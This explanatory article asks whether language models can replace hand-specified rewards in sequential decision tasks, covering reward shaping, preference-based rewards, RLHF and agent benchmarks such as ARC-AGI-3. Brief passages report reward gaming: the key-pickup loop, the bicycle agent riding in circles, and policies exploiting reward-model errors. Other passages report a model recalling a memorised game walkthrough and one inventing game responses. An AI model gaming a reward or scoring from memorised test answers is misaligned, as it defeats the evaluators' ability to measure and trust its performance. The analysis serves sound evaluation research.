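# Whether language models can make sequential decisions without hand-specified reward functions

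## Rewards, instructions and feedback as ways to say what an agent should do

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agent might be a program that plays a game or steers a robot, and the reward is a number it receives after each action. This number usually comes from a hand-specified reward function, which is a formula or program that a person has written. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) report in *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* that designing a reward function for a complex task usually takes a lot of manual trial and error, because most designed rewards turn out to be suboptimal or lead to unintended behaviour.

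A person can also specify a task by describing it in ordinary words to a large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text. Researchers now use these models to choose actions, judge situations and write reward functions for other agents. Whether they can replace a hand-written reward depends on what that reward was used for.

### Sequential decision problems

In a sequential decision problem, each choice affects the situation in which the agent makes the next one. The standard formal version is the Markov decision process, which Cao and colleagues define as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor. The transition function gives the probability of each next state for the current state and action. The reward function assigns a number to each step. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the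 past that matters for the future.

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with the reward at step *t* multiplied by γ^t, where γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. RL looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

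Here *T* is the length of the episode, and the expectation averages over chance in the policy and the environment. Barto explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with γ = 0 maximises only its next reward, and that it becomes more far-sighted as γ approaches 1. For example, a reward of 1 that is 20 steps ahead counts as 0.82 when γ is 0.99, but as 0.12 when γ is 0.9.

Often the agent observes only part of the state, such as the part of a room in front of a camera. This is called partial observation, and a good policy then has to use earlier observations as well as the latest one.

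### One task, specified four ways

Farama Foundation's *Door Key* is a task from MiniGrid, a collection of grid worlds for RL research. A wall with a locked door divides the grid, with the agent and a key on one side and a green goal square on the other. The agent can turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up the key and open the door. It sees only a 7×7 window of squares, so in the largest version, a 16×16 grid, it may have to remember a key it has turned away from.

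The simplest specification is a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) used it for a grid of this kind. The Farama Foundation's own formula also takes speed into account. It gives 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed) for success, so an agent that finishes in half the allowed steps gets 0.55. Both formulas are easy to write but hard to learn from, because every episode returns 0 until the agent happens to fetch the key, open the door and reach the goal in a single episode. Until then, an episode in which the agent carries the key to the door gets the same reward as one in which it only turns in place.

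A shaped reward adds rewards for progress toward the goal. In *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026) give the agent 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.4 for unlocking the door and 1 for reaching the goal. They also add 0.01 for each square the agent moves toward its next subgoal and subtract 0.01 for each square it moves away.

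In their version the agent has no action for putting the key down, so it can earn the key bonus only once. Suppose that it could drop the key, and that every pickup paid 0.2. Picking up and dropping takes two steps, and an agent that did nothing else would earn

$$0.2\,(1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots) = \frac{0.2}{1-\gamma^2}$$

With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, that comes to about 10. Finishing the task gives at most 1.6, leaving aside the small rewards for distance. The best policy under this reward is therefore to stand by the key forever. Such loops occur in practice. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who in 1998 trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

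Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to each step's reward the change in potential:

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Let Φ be 0.2 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise. Picking up the key pays 0.2γ. Dropping it on the next step costs 0.2, which discounting turns into 0.2γ as seen from the moment of the pickup, so the loop earns exactly nothing. The same cancellation runs through a whole episode. Each potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the discounted sum of the added rewards is

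$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^{T}\,\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is 0 wherever the episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. No action can change that term, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of change except rescaling the reward may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) applies the idea to MiniGrid with a potential that counts the objects the agent has picked up at least once, so picking up the same key again doesn't increase it.

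The task can also be stated in a sentence, and Farama Foundation's environment supplies one with every observation: "use the key to open the door and then get to the goal". The sentence gives the order of the steps, which the +1 reward does not, but it doesn't penalize slowness. Following it also requires some knowledge of what keys do to doors. An RL agent that starts from random settings lacks that knowledge and would have to learn from reward how to use the words, whereas a language model has been trained on text that often mentions keys and doors.

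Someone can also specify the task by comparing situations. A judge looks at two snapshots of the grid and picks the one that shows more progress, or neither. The appeal of this, as Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) put it in *Specification gaming*, is that people often find it easier to evaluate an outcome than to specify it explicitly. Klissarov and colleagues used a language model as the judge, an arrangement known as AI feedback. They turned its choices into a reward with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each observation *o* a score *r(o)* and sets the probability that the judge prefers one observation to another:

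$$P(o_1 \succ o_2) = \frac{e^{r(o_1)}}{e^{r(o_1)} + e^{r(o_2)}}$$

If a snapshot with the key in hand scores 1 and a snapshot without it scores 0, the predicted chance that the judge picks the snapshot with the key is 73%. Fitting means adjusting the scores until the predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. In the key-and-door grid, the fitted reward marked both picking up the key and opening the door as important steps. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 10 to every score would fit the judge's choices equally well. But an agent that earned an extra 10 at every step would do better by never reaching the goal.

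### How a language model learns to follow instructions

Language models first learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from text gathered mostly from the web. This stage, called pretraining, uses no reward. It produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a base model given "What is the capital of France?" continues with the same question about Germany and Italy. Pretraining has usually taken most of the computing power used in training. Lambert reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 2.8 million processor-hours to pretrain the model underlying R1 and 147,000 for the RL that followed. The share used for later training has since grown.

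Instruction tuning keeps the same prediction objective but trains the model on instructions paired with good responses. Only errors on the response count, so the model learns to answer rather than to imitate the person asking. It still imitates the example responses, and the objective includes no reward. OpenAI's InstructGPT, from 2022, used roughly 10,000 examples at this stage. Tülu 3, an open model released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2024, used about a million.

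Feedback training brings in a reward. In the version that InstructGPT made standard, people compare responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to their choices, typically with the Bradley–Terry formula. RL then adjusts the language model so that it produces responses with high scores. For mathematics and code, an automatic check of the answer can take the reward model's place, a method that Lambert calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The usual objective for a prompt *x* and a response *y* is

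$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, π_ref, which is the model as it stood before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the new model's own responses, so a response that has become twice as likely adds β × 0.69 to the penalty when the model produces it. Some researchers interpret the same log-ratio as an implicit reward. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy trained to maximise its score without restraint will find responses where the approximation fails. The larger β is, the closer the model stays to its starting point.

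Lambert points out that an episode in this form of RL usually consists of one prompt and one complete response, with a single score at the end, and that the response does not determine the next prompt. Unlike an agent in the grid, the model gets no direct practice in fetching a key now to open a door later. This difference is smaller than it used to be. Lambert describes more recent recipes, which arrived along with coding agents, in which developers train several specialist models with extensive RL and then train a single model to reproduce their skills. A current model that has never played a particular game may well have had a lot of RL on other tasks with many steps.

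### Four jobs of a reward function

In the textbook version of the grid, the +1 reward at the goal serves four purposes, and a designer can use something else for each of them.

The reward specifies the task, which is to reach the green square, and also trains the policy, which learns to increase it. *Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) separates these two roles. The designer supplies an overall measure of performance, and the method learns a reward to train on. The shaped reward of St-Arnaud and colleagues is also a training device, since it rewards the agent for holding a key, which is not a goal in itself. The two roles can also belong to different parties. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) distinguishes a designer, who has the preferences, from an agent that learns from a signal, and allows the designer to observe more than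 the agent does.

The reward also ranks options at run time, usually through a value estimate, which is a prediction of future return. An agent beside the key can compare the predicted returns of picking it up and turning left, then choose the action with the higher value. Q-learning, a classic RL method, chooses actions this way. The ranking can continue after training has stopped, and it can apply to actions that another system proposed.

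Researchers still have to score the result. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) observes that any performance metric ranks policies, and that different metrics typically rank them differently. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating the training reward as the metric. It advises researchers to plot measures of the task that the reward does not include, since a rising reward is not enough evidence of success.

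Klissarov and colleagues stated the task in a written prompt and trained the agent with a reward from the language model. The agent had no access to the environment's own reward. They measured the outcome by success rate, except in the dungeon game NetHack, where they used the in-game score. Training therefore used no hand-written reward, but somebody had still written the test of success and the scoring rules. An instruction can replace a reward as the statement of the task, but it does not measure whether the agent has carried the task out.

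### Three meanings of "without a reward function"

"Without hand-specified reward functions" can mean that nobody wrote a reward function for the task. An agent that trains on preferences between snapshots of the grid fits this meaning. It still maximises a reward at every step, but that reward came from judgements rather than a formula. Klissarov and colleagues use this meaning when they argue that rewards from language models reduce the need for human-designed ones. Their phrase "without fine-tuning" is easy to misread because, although the language model's weights stay fixed in their main experiments, a separate agent still goes through RL on each task.

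It can also mean that no RL takes place on the task. A chat model that receives the sentence about the key, sees the grid and picks its moves one by one fits this description. So does a system that uses a hand-written +1 only to rank the moves that a model proposes, even though it has a reward function. The agent that trains on preferences does not, because it uses RL, although its reward is not hand-written. Showing that a method works without a hand-written reward is therefore little evidence that it works without RL, and vice versa.

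The strictest meaning is that no reward was used at any stage of making the model. Models trained with feedback fail this test on every task, even tasks their developers never thought of, because their training used either a reward model or a hand-written check of answers. A model whose training ended with instruction tuning may also fail, because its training examples may have come from models that were trained further with feedback. The instruction data for Tülu 3 was mostly synthetic, and Lambert lists among its sources Llama 3.1 405B, from a model family that Meta trained with human feedback.

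## How a language model is tested in place of a reinforcement learning agent

### The test loop

An RL environment usually gives an agent arrays of numbers or images and takes a number back, such as 3 for "move left". To test a language model in the same environment, researchers put a program called a harness between the two. The harness passes observations to the model, stores any notes the model keeps, and carries out the model's actions.

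The harness first turns the observation into a format the model can read. *Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) presents a key-and-door puzzle in five formats: a grid of letters and symbols, a description in sentences, a list of objects with their coordinates, a picture, and raw arrays. In the sentence version, the model reads that a gold key is one step ahead and a closed gold door is three steps to its right.

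The harness then adds a description of the task and, usually, a list of the legal actions. Berseth's prompt numbers six actions from 0 (do nothing) to 5 (use the object in front) and asks for one number in reply. Some tests leave the list out. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a set of 122 text-game tasks, asks only for a short phrase, so the model has to find out which phrases the game accepts.

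Next, the harness maps the model's words onto an action. This is easy if the reply is a single number, but free text can cause errors. Cui and colleagues pass each reply to the game unchanged. Claude Opus 4.8 often continued past its first command and invented the game's responses. It did this in 478 of the 1,100 replies they audited, and its average score on matching games fell from 38.9% to 5.3%, a drop that could be mistaken for bad play. They now give such models an action tool that accepts one command at a time.

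The environment carries out the action and returns a new observation, and the cycle repeats until the agent reaches the goal or runs out of steps. The software for this is fairly standard. *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a single wrapper that describes the task and the actions, translates observations into text and parses the model's replies.

When the episode ends, the researchers score it, typically with the environment's own reward, which the model may never see. In *LLF-Bench* (2023), agents learn from feedback in words, and only the evaluators use the reward that the environments return at every step. Such a test uses a reward function for only one of its four jobs, scoring the result. A mistake in the scoring rule would still distort the test's results, even if it never influenced the model.

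### Success rate, normalised return and sample efficiency

The success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal. It ignores how quickly the agent got there, and it can't be averaged sensibly with scores from games that count points. Researchers therefore often use a normalised return, which compares the agent's average return with that of a random policy and a reference policy:

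$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{R_{\text{agent}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{reference}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

Normalised return is scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the reference policy scores 1. Suppose a model plays the key-and-door grid 20 times under the Farama Foundation's formula, which gives a smaller reward for slower success. It succeeds ten times, using 30% of the allowed steps each time, so the reward for each success is 0.73 and the average return is 0.365. If a random policy averages 0.05 and the reference policy 0.95, the normalised return is (0.365 − 0.05) ÷ (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.35, although the success rate is 50%.

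A score of 1 means matching the reference, which differs between papers. Berseth uses a program written for each task, and in most cases it plays close to perfectly. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, use the best policy that RL found, so a 1 in their results means only that the language model did as well as RL.

Sample efficiency is about how much experience an agent needs, usually measured as the number of environment steps it takes to reach a target. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) set a target of 80% success on an 8×8 key-and-door grid. DreamerV3, an RL algorithm that learns to predict its environment, needed 400,000 steps. A coding agent running GPT-6 Astra, which wrote its policy as a program, needed 1,789, about 224 times fewer.

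The number of steps an agent has used depends on which steps are counted. Zhang and colleagues count every step whose result the coding agent could see, including failed attempts, but not the separate episodes they used to grade it. By this rule, a chat model that starts playing without practice has used zero steps before its first graded episode. A count of zero shows that the model skipped training, but not how well it would learn if it had to.

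### The TextGym comparison of 2023

In *Can language agents be alternatives to PPO?*, Sheng, Huang and colleagues (2023) made an early direct comparison between language agents and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of the most widely used RL algorithms. They built a text interface, TextGym, for eight small environments from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection for RL research: Blackjack, CartPole, CliffWalking, Taxi, Acrobot, LunarLander and two versions of MountainCar. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, TextGym turned four numbers into sentences about the cart's position and speed and the pole's tilt.

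Seven language agents played, all built on GPT-3.5. They differed in their prompting, for example in whether the model reasoned step by step or reviewed its earlier episodes. Each agent played with five levels of help, and the level made a clear difference to the number of environments that the agents could solve:

| Level | Help in addition to the documentation | Environments solved, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
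| 1 | None | 2 |
| 2 | Five episodes of random play | 2 |
| 3 | Five episodes of the agent's own play | 4 |
| 4 | Five episodes of play by a trained RL agent | 2 |
| 5 | Advice written by a person | 4 |

Expert help sometimes made an agent's decisions worse. After seeing two correct Blackjack examples in which the player should stop drawing cards, one agent stopped at 14 against a dealer's ace. It should have drawn another card, as it had done without the examples.

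Counting the best language agent in each environment, language agents solved five of the eight environments and PPO solved six. No language agent solved Acrobot, Taxi or LunarLander, but at least one solved the continuous version of MountainCar, where PPO failed. In a separate trial on FrozenLake, a grid with slippery ice, Sheng and colleagues' own agent scored 0 in every episode. The language agents practiced for at most five episodes, compared with 20,000 for PPO.

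These figures overstate how well the language agents did. The total of five is based on the best results across seven agents and five levels of help. The threshold for "solved" was also low. In CartPole, an agent had to score more than 40 out of 200. On a scale from 0 at that threshold to 1 at the best RL score, the best language agent got 0.19 and PPO got 1.00. The 20,000 episodes were a fixed training budget, so they don't show how soon PPO first succeeded.

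TextGym also did not test whether a model can do without a reward function. The agents received documentation that described the reward, and their memory listed the reward for each step. The study removed RL training on the task but still gave the agents the hand-written reward in the prompt.

Sheng and colleagues called their study preliminary, and researchers have since tested far stronger models. Berseth's benchmark has 37 grid tasks at four levels of difficulty. GPT-5 mini, which saw only the task description and the current grid, reached a normalised return of 0.309. PPO reached 0.287 after training for two million steps on each combination of task and difficulty. GPT-5 mini was a budget model, and Berseth did not test the flagship models. PPO came close to the language model only because it trained on hand-written shaped rewards. In shorter runs of 500,000 steps, it scored 0.226 with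 shaped rewards and 0.074 when the reward came only at the end.

### What makes the scores hard to compare

A language model starts with knowledge from its training text, while PPO starts from scratch. Sheng and colleagues measured part of this advantage by removing the description of the game and its goal from the prompt. The final median score fell from 88 to −1 in continuous MountainCar, but only from 16 to 15 in Blackjack, because GPT-3.5 could still identify the game from the words "dealer", "hit" and "stick".

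A memorised solution to a game, unlike knowledge of its rules, does not help a model play other games. Cui and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning summary for its first move in the text adventure *Zork I* included the sentence "I know the classic walkthrough". *OmniGameArena* (2026) found that models could recognise many of the games in existing benchmarks and recall how they work. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) found that models whose output was closer to the published script of the courtroom game *Ace Attorney* scored higher, but a similar check on images from *Super Mario Bros* showed no clear link with performance.

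To keep a model from relying on memory, researchers can test it on something new. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill drew a new maze after their model reproduced a published one from memory. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 text games with hidden rules for *Learn2Play Bench*, and some of the rules contradict common sense. In one game, the player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, not by working hard. An agent can't have read that rule, so it has to find it by playing.

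It is difficult to give a language model and a reinforcement learning agent the same interaction budget, because five episodes would be far too few for PPO and two million steps would be very expensive for a large language model. Scores also depend on the length of the test. On the 54 human-written games in *TALES*, GPT-6 Astra scored 24.9 after 100 steps and 66.9 after 500. Even a written walkthrough scores only 58.2 in the first 100 steps, so 24.9 is better compared with that than with the maximum of 100.

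Some language agents can also read the environment's source code, which gives them the exact transition and reward functions that an RL agent has to infer from play. In LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, the coding agent of Zhang and colleagues reached the target score after 20,316 steps, while PPO needed 2,133,333. The coding agent had read much of what PPO had to learn by trial and error, so this 105-fold difference is not a measure of how much faster the language model learns. The finished programs did play on equal terms, since they received the same observations as the RL policies. Li and colleagues remove the advantage of reading the code by giving agents no access to it.

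The harness can affect scores as much as the model does. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, scored 0.023 when Berseth's prompt asked only for an action and 0.228 when the prompt let it reason for two to four sentences. Li and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-SOL in two coding harnesses, and its average peak score was 57.0 in the open-source OpenCode and 74.3 in OpenAI's own Codex.

A single addition to the prompt can have a similar effect. Cui and colleagues report that another small model, Qwen3-8B, scored 18% on a set of cooking games with their plain prompt and 39% when the prompt listed the valid actions at each step. They regard the list as privileged information, because a player would not have it. But an RL agent in a grid world gets its possible actions as a fixed list, so it isn't obvious which prompt is fair. It seems best to treat any published score as a measure of the model and harness together.

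The last difficulty is cost, which the number of environment steps doesn't measure. *MyAG* (2026), a framework for building language agents, counts the cost of running the model separately from the cost of acting in the environment, and notes that the field has no widely adopted way to measure an agent's efficiency. The TextGym experiments used about 64 hours and $2,600 of access to OpenAI's models, while PPO's network had only around 9,000 adjustable numbers and could run on almost any computer.

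The costs of the two methods also come at different times. Berseth paid about $180 for GPT-5 mini to play 3,700 episodes, or roughly 5 cents each. Training PPO took about 150 hours on a high-end graphics processor, after which each further episode cost almost nothing. The language model may well be cheaper for a few thousand episodes, but a million would cost about $49,000 at the same price, and the trained policy would probably be cheaper at that scale.

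Calling a large model at every step is also slow. According to *SpeedrunBench* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro needed 406.5 hours to clear a Pokémon game. Such delays are tolerable in a game that waits for the player, but not when controlling a robot that needs many commands per second.

### The practitioner's reply

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill call their comparison with RL "intentionally asymmetric". They want to measure how far pretraining can replace interaction with the environment, which they couldn't do if both methods had the same starting point. They also argue that a practitioner is free to choose between a method that learns from scratch and one that uses a pretrained model. A warehouse operator, for example, cares whether the policy works and has no reason to put the model at a disadvantage because its training data included text about warehouses.

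This answers the complaint about unequal knowledge well, and also the one about source code when the user owns the simulator. It answers the complaint about memorisation less well. The warehouse is not in the training data in the way that *Zork I* is, so its manager can learn very little from a score that rests on a remembered walkthrough. The missing cost figures also matter more to a practitioner, who has to pay for every call to the model. And if the warehouse has quirks that nobody has written about, the manager needs to know whether the model can learn them from experience, which a single score on a familiar game does not show.

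## The view that an instruction is enough: models that choose every action

The simplest way to do without a reward function is to tell a language model what to do and let it choose every action. The argument for this starts with the training text, which includes recipes, repair manuals, game walkthroughs and forum posts that record what people did when they wanted something. A model that predicts such text well has to predict what a person with a given goal would do next, which is close to what a policy does. Instruction tuning then teaches the model to treat a user's instruction as the goal. Neither stage needs a reward, and nobody has to write one for the task.

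Such a model computes its policy from the instruction *g* and the history of observations and actions:

$$\pi(a_t \mid g, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t) = P_{\text{LM}}\big(a_t \mid \text{prompt}(g, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)\big)$$

This formula contains no reward, which supporters of the view can count as a strength, since the model has no bonus to collect by picking up the same key over and over. But the formula also doesn't ensure that a likely action is a good one. RL changes a policy to increase its return, while a pretrained model gives high probability to whatever usually comes next in similar text, including common mistakes. The view therefore depends on how often likely actions are also good, which only experiments can determine.

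### From written plans to agents that keep notes

In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) used VirtualHome, a simulated household, to test the claim about knowledge. They tested GPT-3 and Codex, a relative of GPT-3 trained on program code. "Zero-shot" means that the models had no training on the task. Each prompt gave one example of a chore with its steps, followed by the name of a new chore. The plans often looked sensible to human judges, but the simulator could run only 18% of those from Codex, because it accepts a fixed set of actions and the model's wording was unrestricted. Huang and colleagues then used a second language model to replace each step with the permitted action closest in meaning, and added the replacement to the prompt before asking for the next step. The simulator could then run 79% of the plans, but judges found fewer of them correct,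 probably because the closest permitted action did not always match the original step's meaning.

A more basic weakness was that the model wrote every step without seeing the house. If there was no milk in the fridge, the plan would still include pouring it.

In *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), short for reasoning and acting, a language model alternates between thoughts, actions and observations. A thought is a line of text that changes nothing in the environment but stays in the prompt, where it can influence later choices. Asked to put a clean pan on a table, the model might write that it has to find a pan first and that pans are usually near the stove. It then goes to the stove, reads what is there, and looks elsewhere if there is no pan.

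In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, Google's PaLM model completed 71% of the tasks this way with the best of six prompts. With prompts that contained actions but no thoughts, it completed 45%. An agent trained to imitate about 100,000 examples of expert play for each type of task completed 37%. In WebShop, a simulated shopping site, ReAct bought a fully suitable item in 40% of cases, compared with 29% for an agent trained by imitation and RL and 60% for human experts.

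These results are good evidence that pretraining supplies usable knowledge about chores and shopping. They don't support the view's other claim, that instruction tuning supplies the goal, because GPT-3, Codex and PaLM were base models. The examples in their prompts showed what a goal looks like and how to pursue one.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023) added notes that last longer than an episode. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short account of what went wrong and reads it before trying again. Within 12 attempts, it completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks. The model's weights never changed, but the method needs some sign that an attempt has failed. Agents now commonly combine the two ideas by keeping recent thoughts and observations in the prompt and saving notes or files that remain available when the prompt gets too long.

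### One model before and after reinforcement learning

Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) ran an early direct test of pretraining plus instruction tuning in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*. They used Flan-T5, a Google model with 780 million parameters that had received instruction tuning but not feedback training. The environment was BabyAI-Text, which describes a grid world in sentences and sets goals such as going to a particular object or picking it up.

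Carta and colleagues didn't ask the model to write a reply. They measured how probable it considered the words of each permitted action after the prompt *p*, and rescaled these probabilities so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi(a \mid p) = \frac{P_{\text{LM}}(a \mid p)}{\sum_{a'} P_{\text{LM}}(a' \mid p)}$$

Suppose there are three actions, and the model gives "go forward" a probability of 0.24, "turn left" 0.06 and "pick up" 0.02. Rescaled to sum to 1, these probabilities make the policy go forward 75% of the time, turn left 19% and pick up 6%. Under this rule the model can't choose an illegal action, so bad formatting can't explain a poor score.

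Flan-T5 did poorly in this form. Carta and colleagues then trained it with PPO on the environment's reward for reaching the goal, and it learned to solve most episodes. A network with the same design but without the pretrained weights learned much more slowly. Pretraining therefore made RL faster but didn't make it unnecessary, at least for a model this small and this old. GPT-5 mini later scored slightly above PPO on Berseth's grid tasks without any practice on them. But it differs from Flan-T5 in size, training text and feedback training, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one of these.

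### The missing comparison

A proper test would run the base, instruction-tuned and feedback-trained versions of one pretrained model through the same harness on the same long tasks. Such comparisons are rarely published. Yao and colleagues came close when they repeated the ALFWorld test with a GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions. It completed 78% of the tasks, compared with 71% for PaLM, and they suggested instruction training as a possible reason. This is only weak evidence that instruction training helped, because the two models came from different companies and differed in almost everything else.

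In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared base models with versions of the same models that had further training. Some of their tests were simple games such as rock-paper-scissors, in which a player does best by being unpredictable. The base models did better, and the models with further training became almost fully predictable in some situations. This is evidence that later training can make a model worse at making decisions, but guessing games are very different from tasks that require a sequence of steps, such as fetching a key to open a door.

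Nobody can therefore say how much of a current agent's skill comes from pretraining and how much from feedback. This matters for the view that an instruction is enough, because the strongest results supporting it all come from models trained with both.

### ARC-AGI-3, a test without rules or a stated goal

Household chores suit a language model well because people have written about them at length and the task is stated in a sentence. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, offers neither advantage. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent gets a 64×64 grid at each step, in which every square has one of 16 colours, and a set of legal actions. It gets no list of objects, no rules, no goal and no shaped reward, so a model instructed to play must work out what counts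 as winning. The games assume only elementary notions such as objects and shapes, so knowledge of everyday life is of little use.

According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), each action returns only the current level number and a text version of the new grid. The level number is therefore the only sign of success. The models have no information about how ARC Prize will score them and no access to their score.

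That score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. It compares the number of actions the agent took on each level with a baseline from first-time human players, then combines the results across games. An agent gets 100% only if it completes every level of every game at least as efficiently as the baseline. If the baseline for a level is 20 actions, an agent that finishes in 60 gets less than full credit.

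The baseline is demanding. People can solve all of the games, but OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. A score of 50% on those games is therefore about average for a human tester.

Because the measure counts every exploratory move, it also heavily penalizes learning by trial and error. An RL algorithm that solved a game after a million steps would score close to zero. ARC-AGI-3 is therefore a good test of how quickly an agent can understand something new, but a poor test of whether RL would eventually produce a better policy.

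### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

ARC Prize takes its official scores from a "semi-private" set of games that it doesn't publish. The best model at launch scored 0.51%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that two later models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, also scored below 1%. It adds that ARC Prize analyzed 160 runs by the two models and attributed their failures to recurring reasoning errors. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains that staff found these errors by writing a correct strategy for each public game and having coding agents compare it with the models' recorded reasoning.

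GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July. Two weeks later Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), completed five public games that no model had beaten before. GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, and that it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

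By December several models were close to the maximum. The figures below combine ARC Prize's *Results* with the three most recent models' standard-harness scores from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Released | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
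| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The harness even changes which model comes first. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the provider adapter, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points without it. The results page shows one score per model, but GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% comes from the standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% comes from the adapter, so comparing them exaggerates the progress. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, found that the comparison between 99.9% and 7.8% had circulated widely when GPT-6 Astra came out. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still an eightfold rise in two months.

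Not every recent model shares in it. Inkling 2 Small, released in November by Thinking Machines, scores 81.7% on the older ARC-AGI-2, where the task is to infer a rule from a few example grids, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 showed the same pattern in July, with 92.5% and 7.8%. A model can evidently be good at finding a rule in the examples it is given and still be bad at finding one by acting.

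### What the two harnesses change

The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember, and neither gives the model any information about the games. ARC Prize defines the standard harness as a minimal interface, the same for every company's models, that carries forward whatever notes the model keeps. The provider adapter uses the company's own memory features. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, and when a conversation gets too long, it replaces the older part with a summary, a process called compaction.

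OpenAI had shown in July how much this matters. The official harness at the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

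ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out company-specific settings to keep the comparison between models fair, The Decoder reported. Publishing both scores was a sensible way to settle the dispute, because the standard harness is better for ranking models on equal terms, while the adapter comes closer to what a customer would get. The adapter is also more relevant to whether a model can act on an instruction, since nobody would deliberately deploy an agent that forgets its plan after every move.

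GPT-6 Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort fit this explanation. In the standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at the maximum, while the test's cost fell from about $48,000 to $26,000 because the model solved games in fewer actions. With the adapter, effort made little difference. Scores from medium effort upwards ranged from 98.4% to 99.9%, and Constantin notes that the model scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none. In the standard harness, the model seems to have spent much of its reasoning recovering what it had known a moment before.

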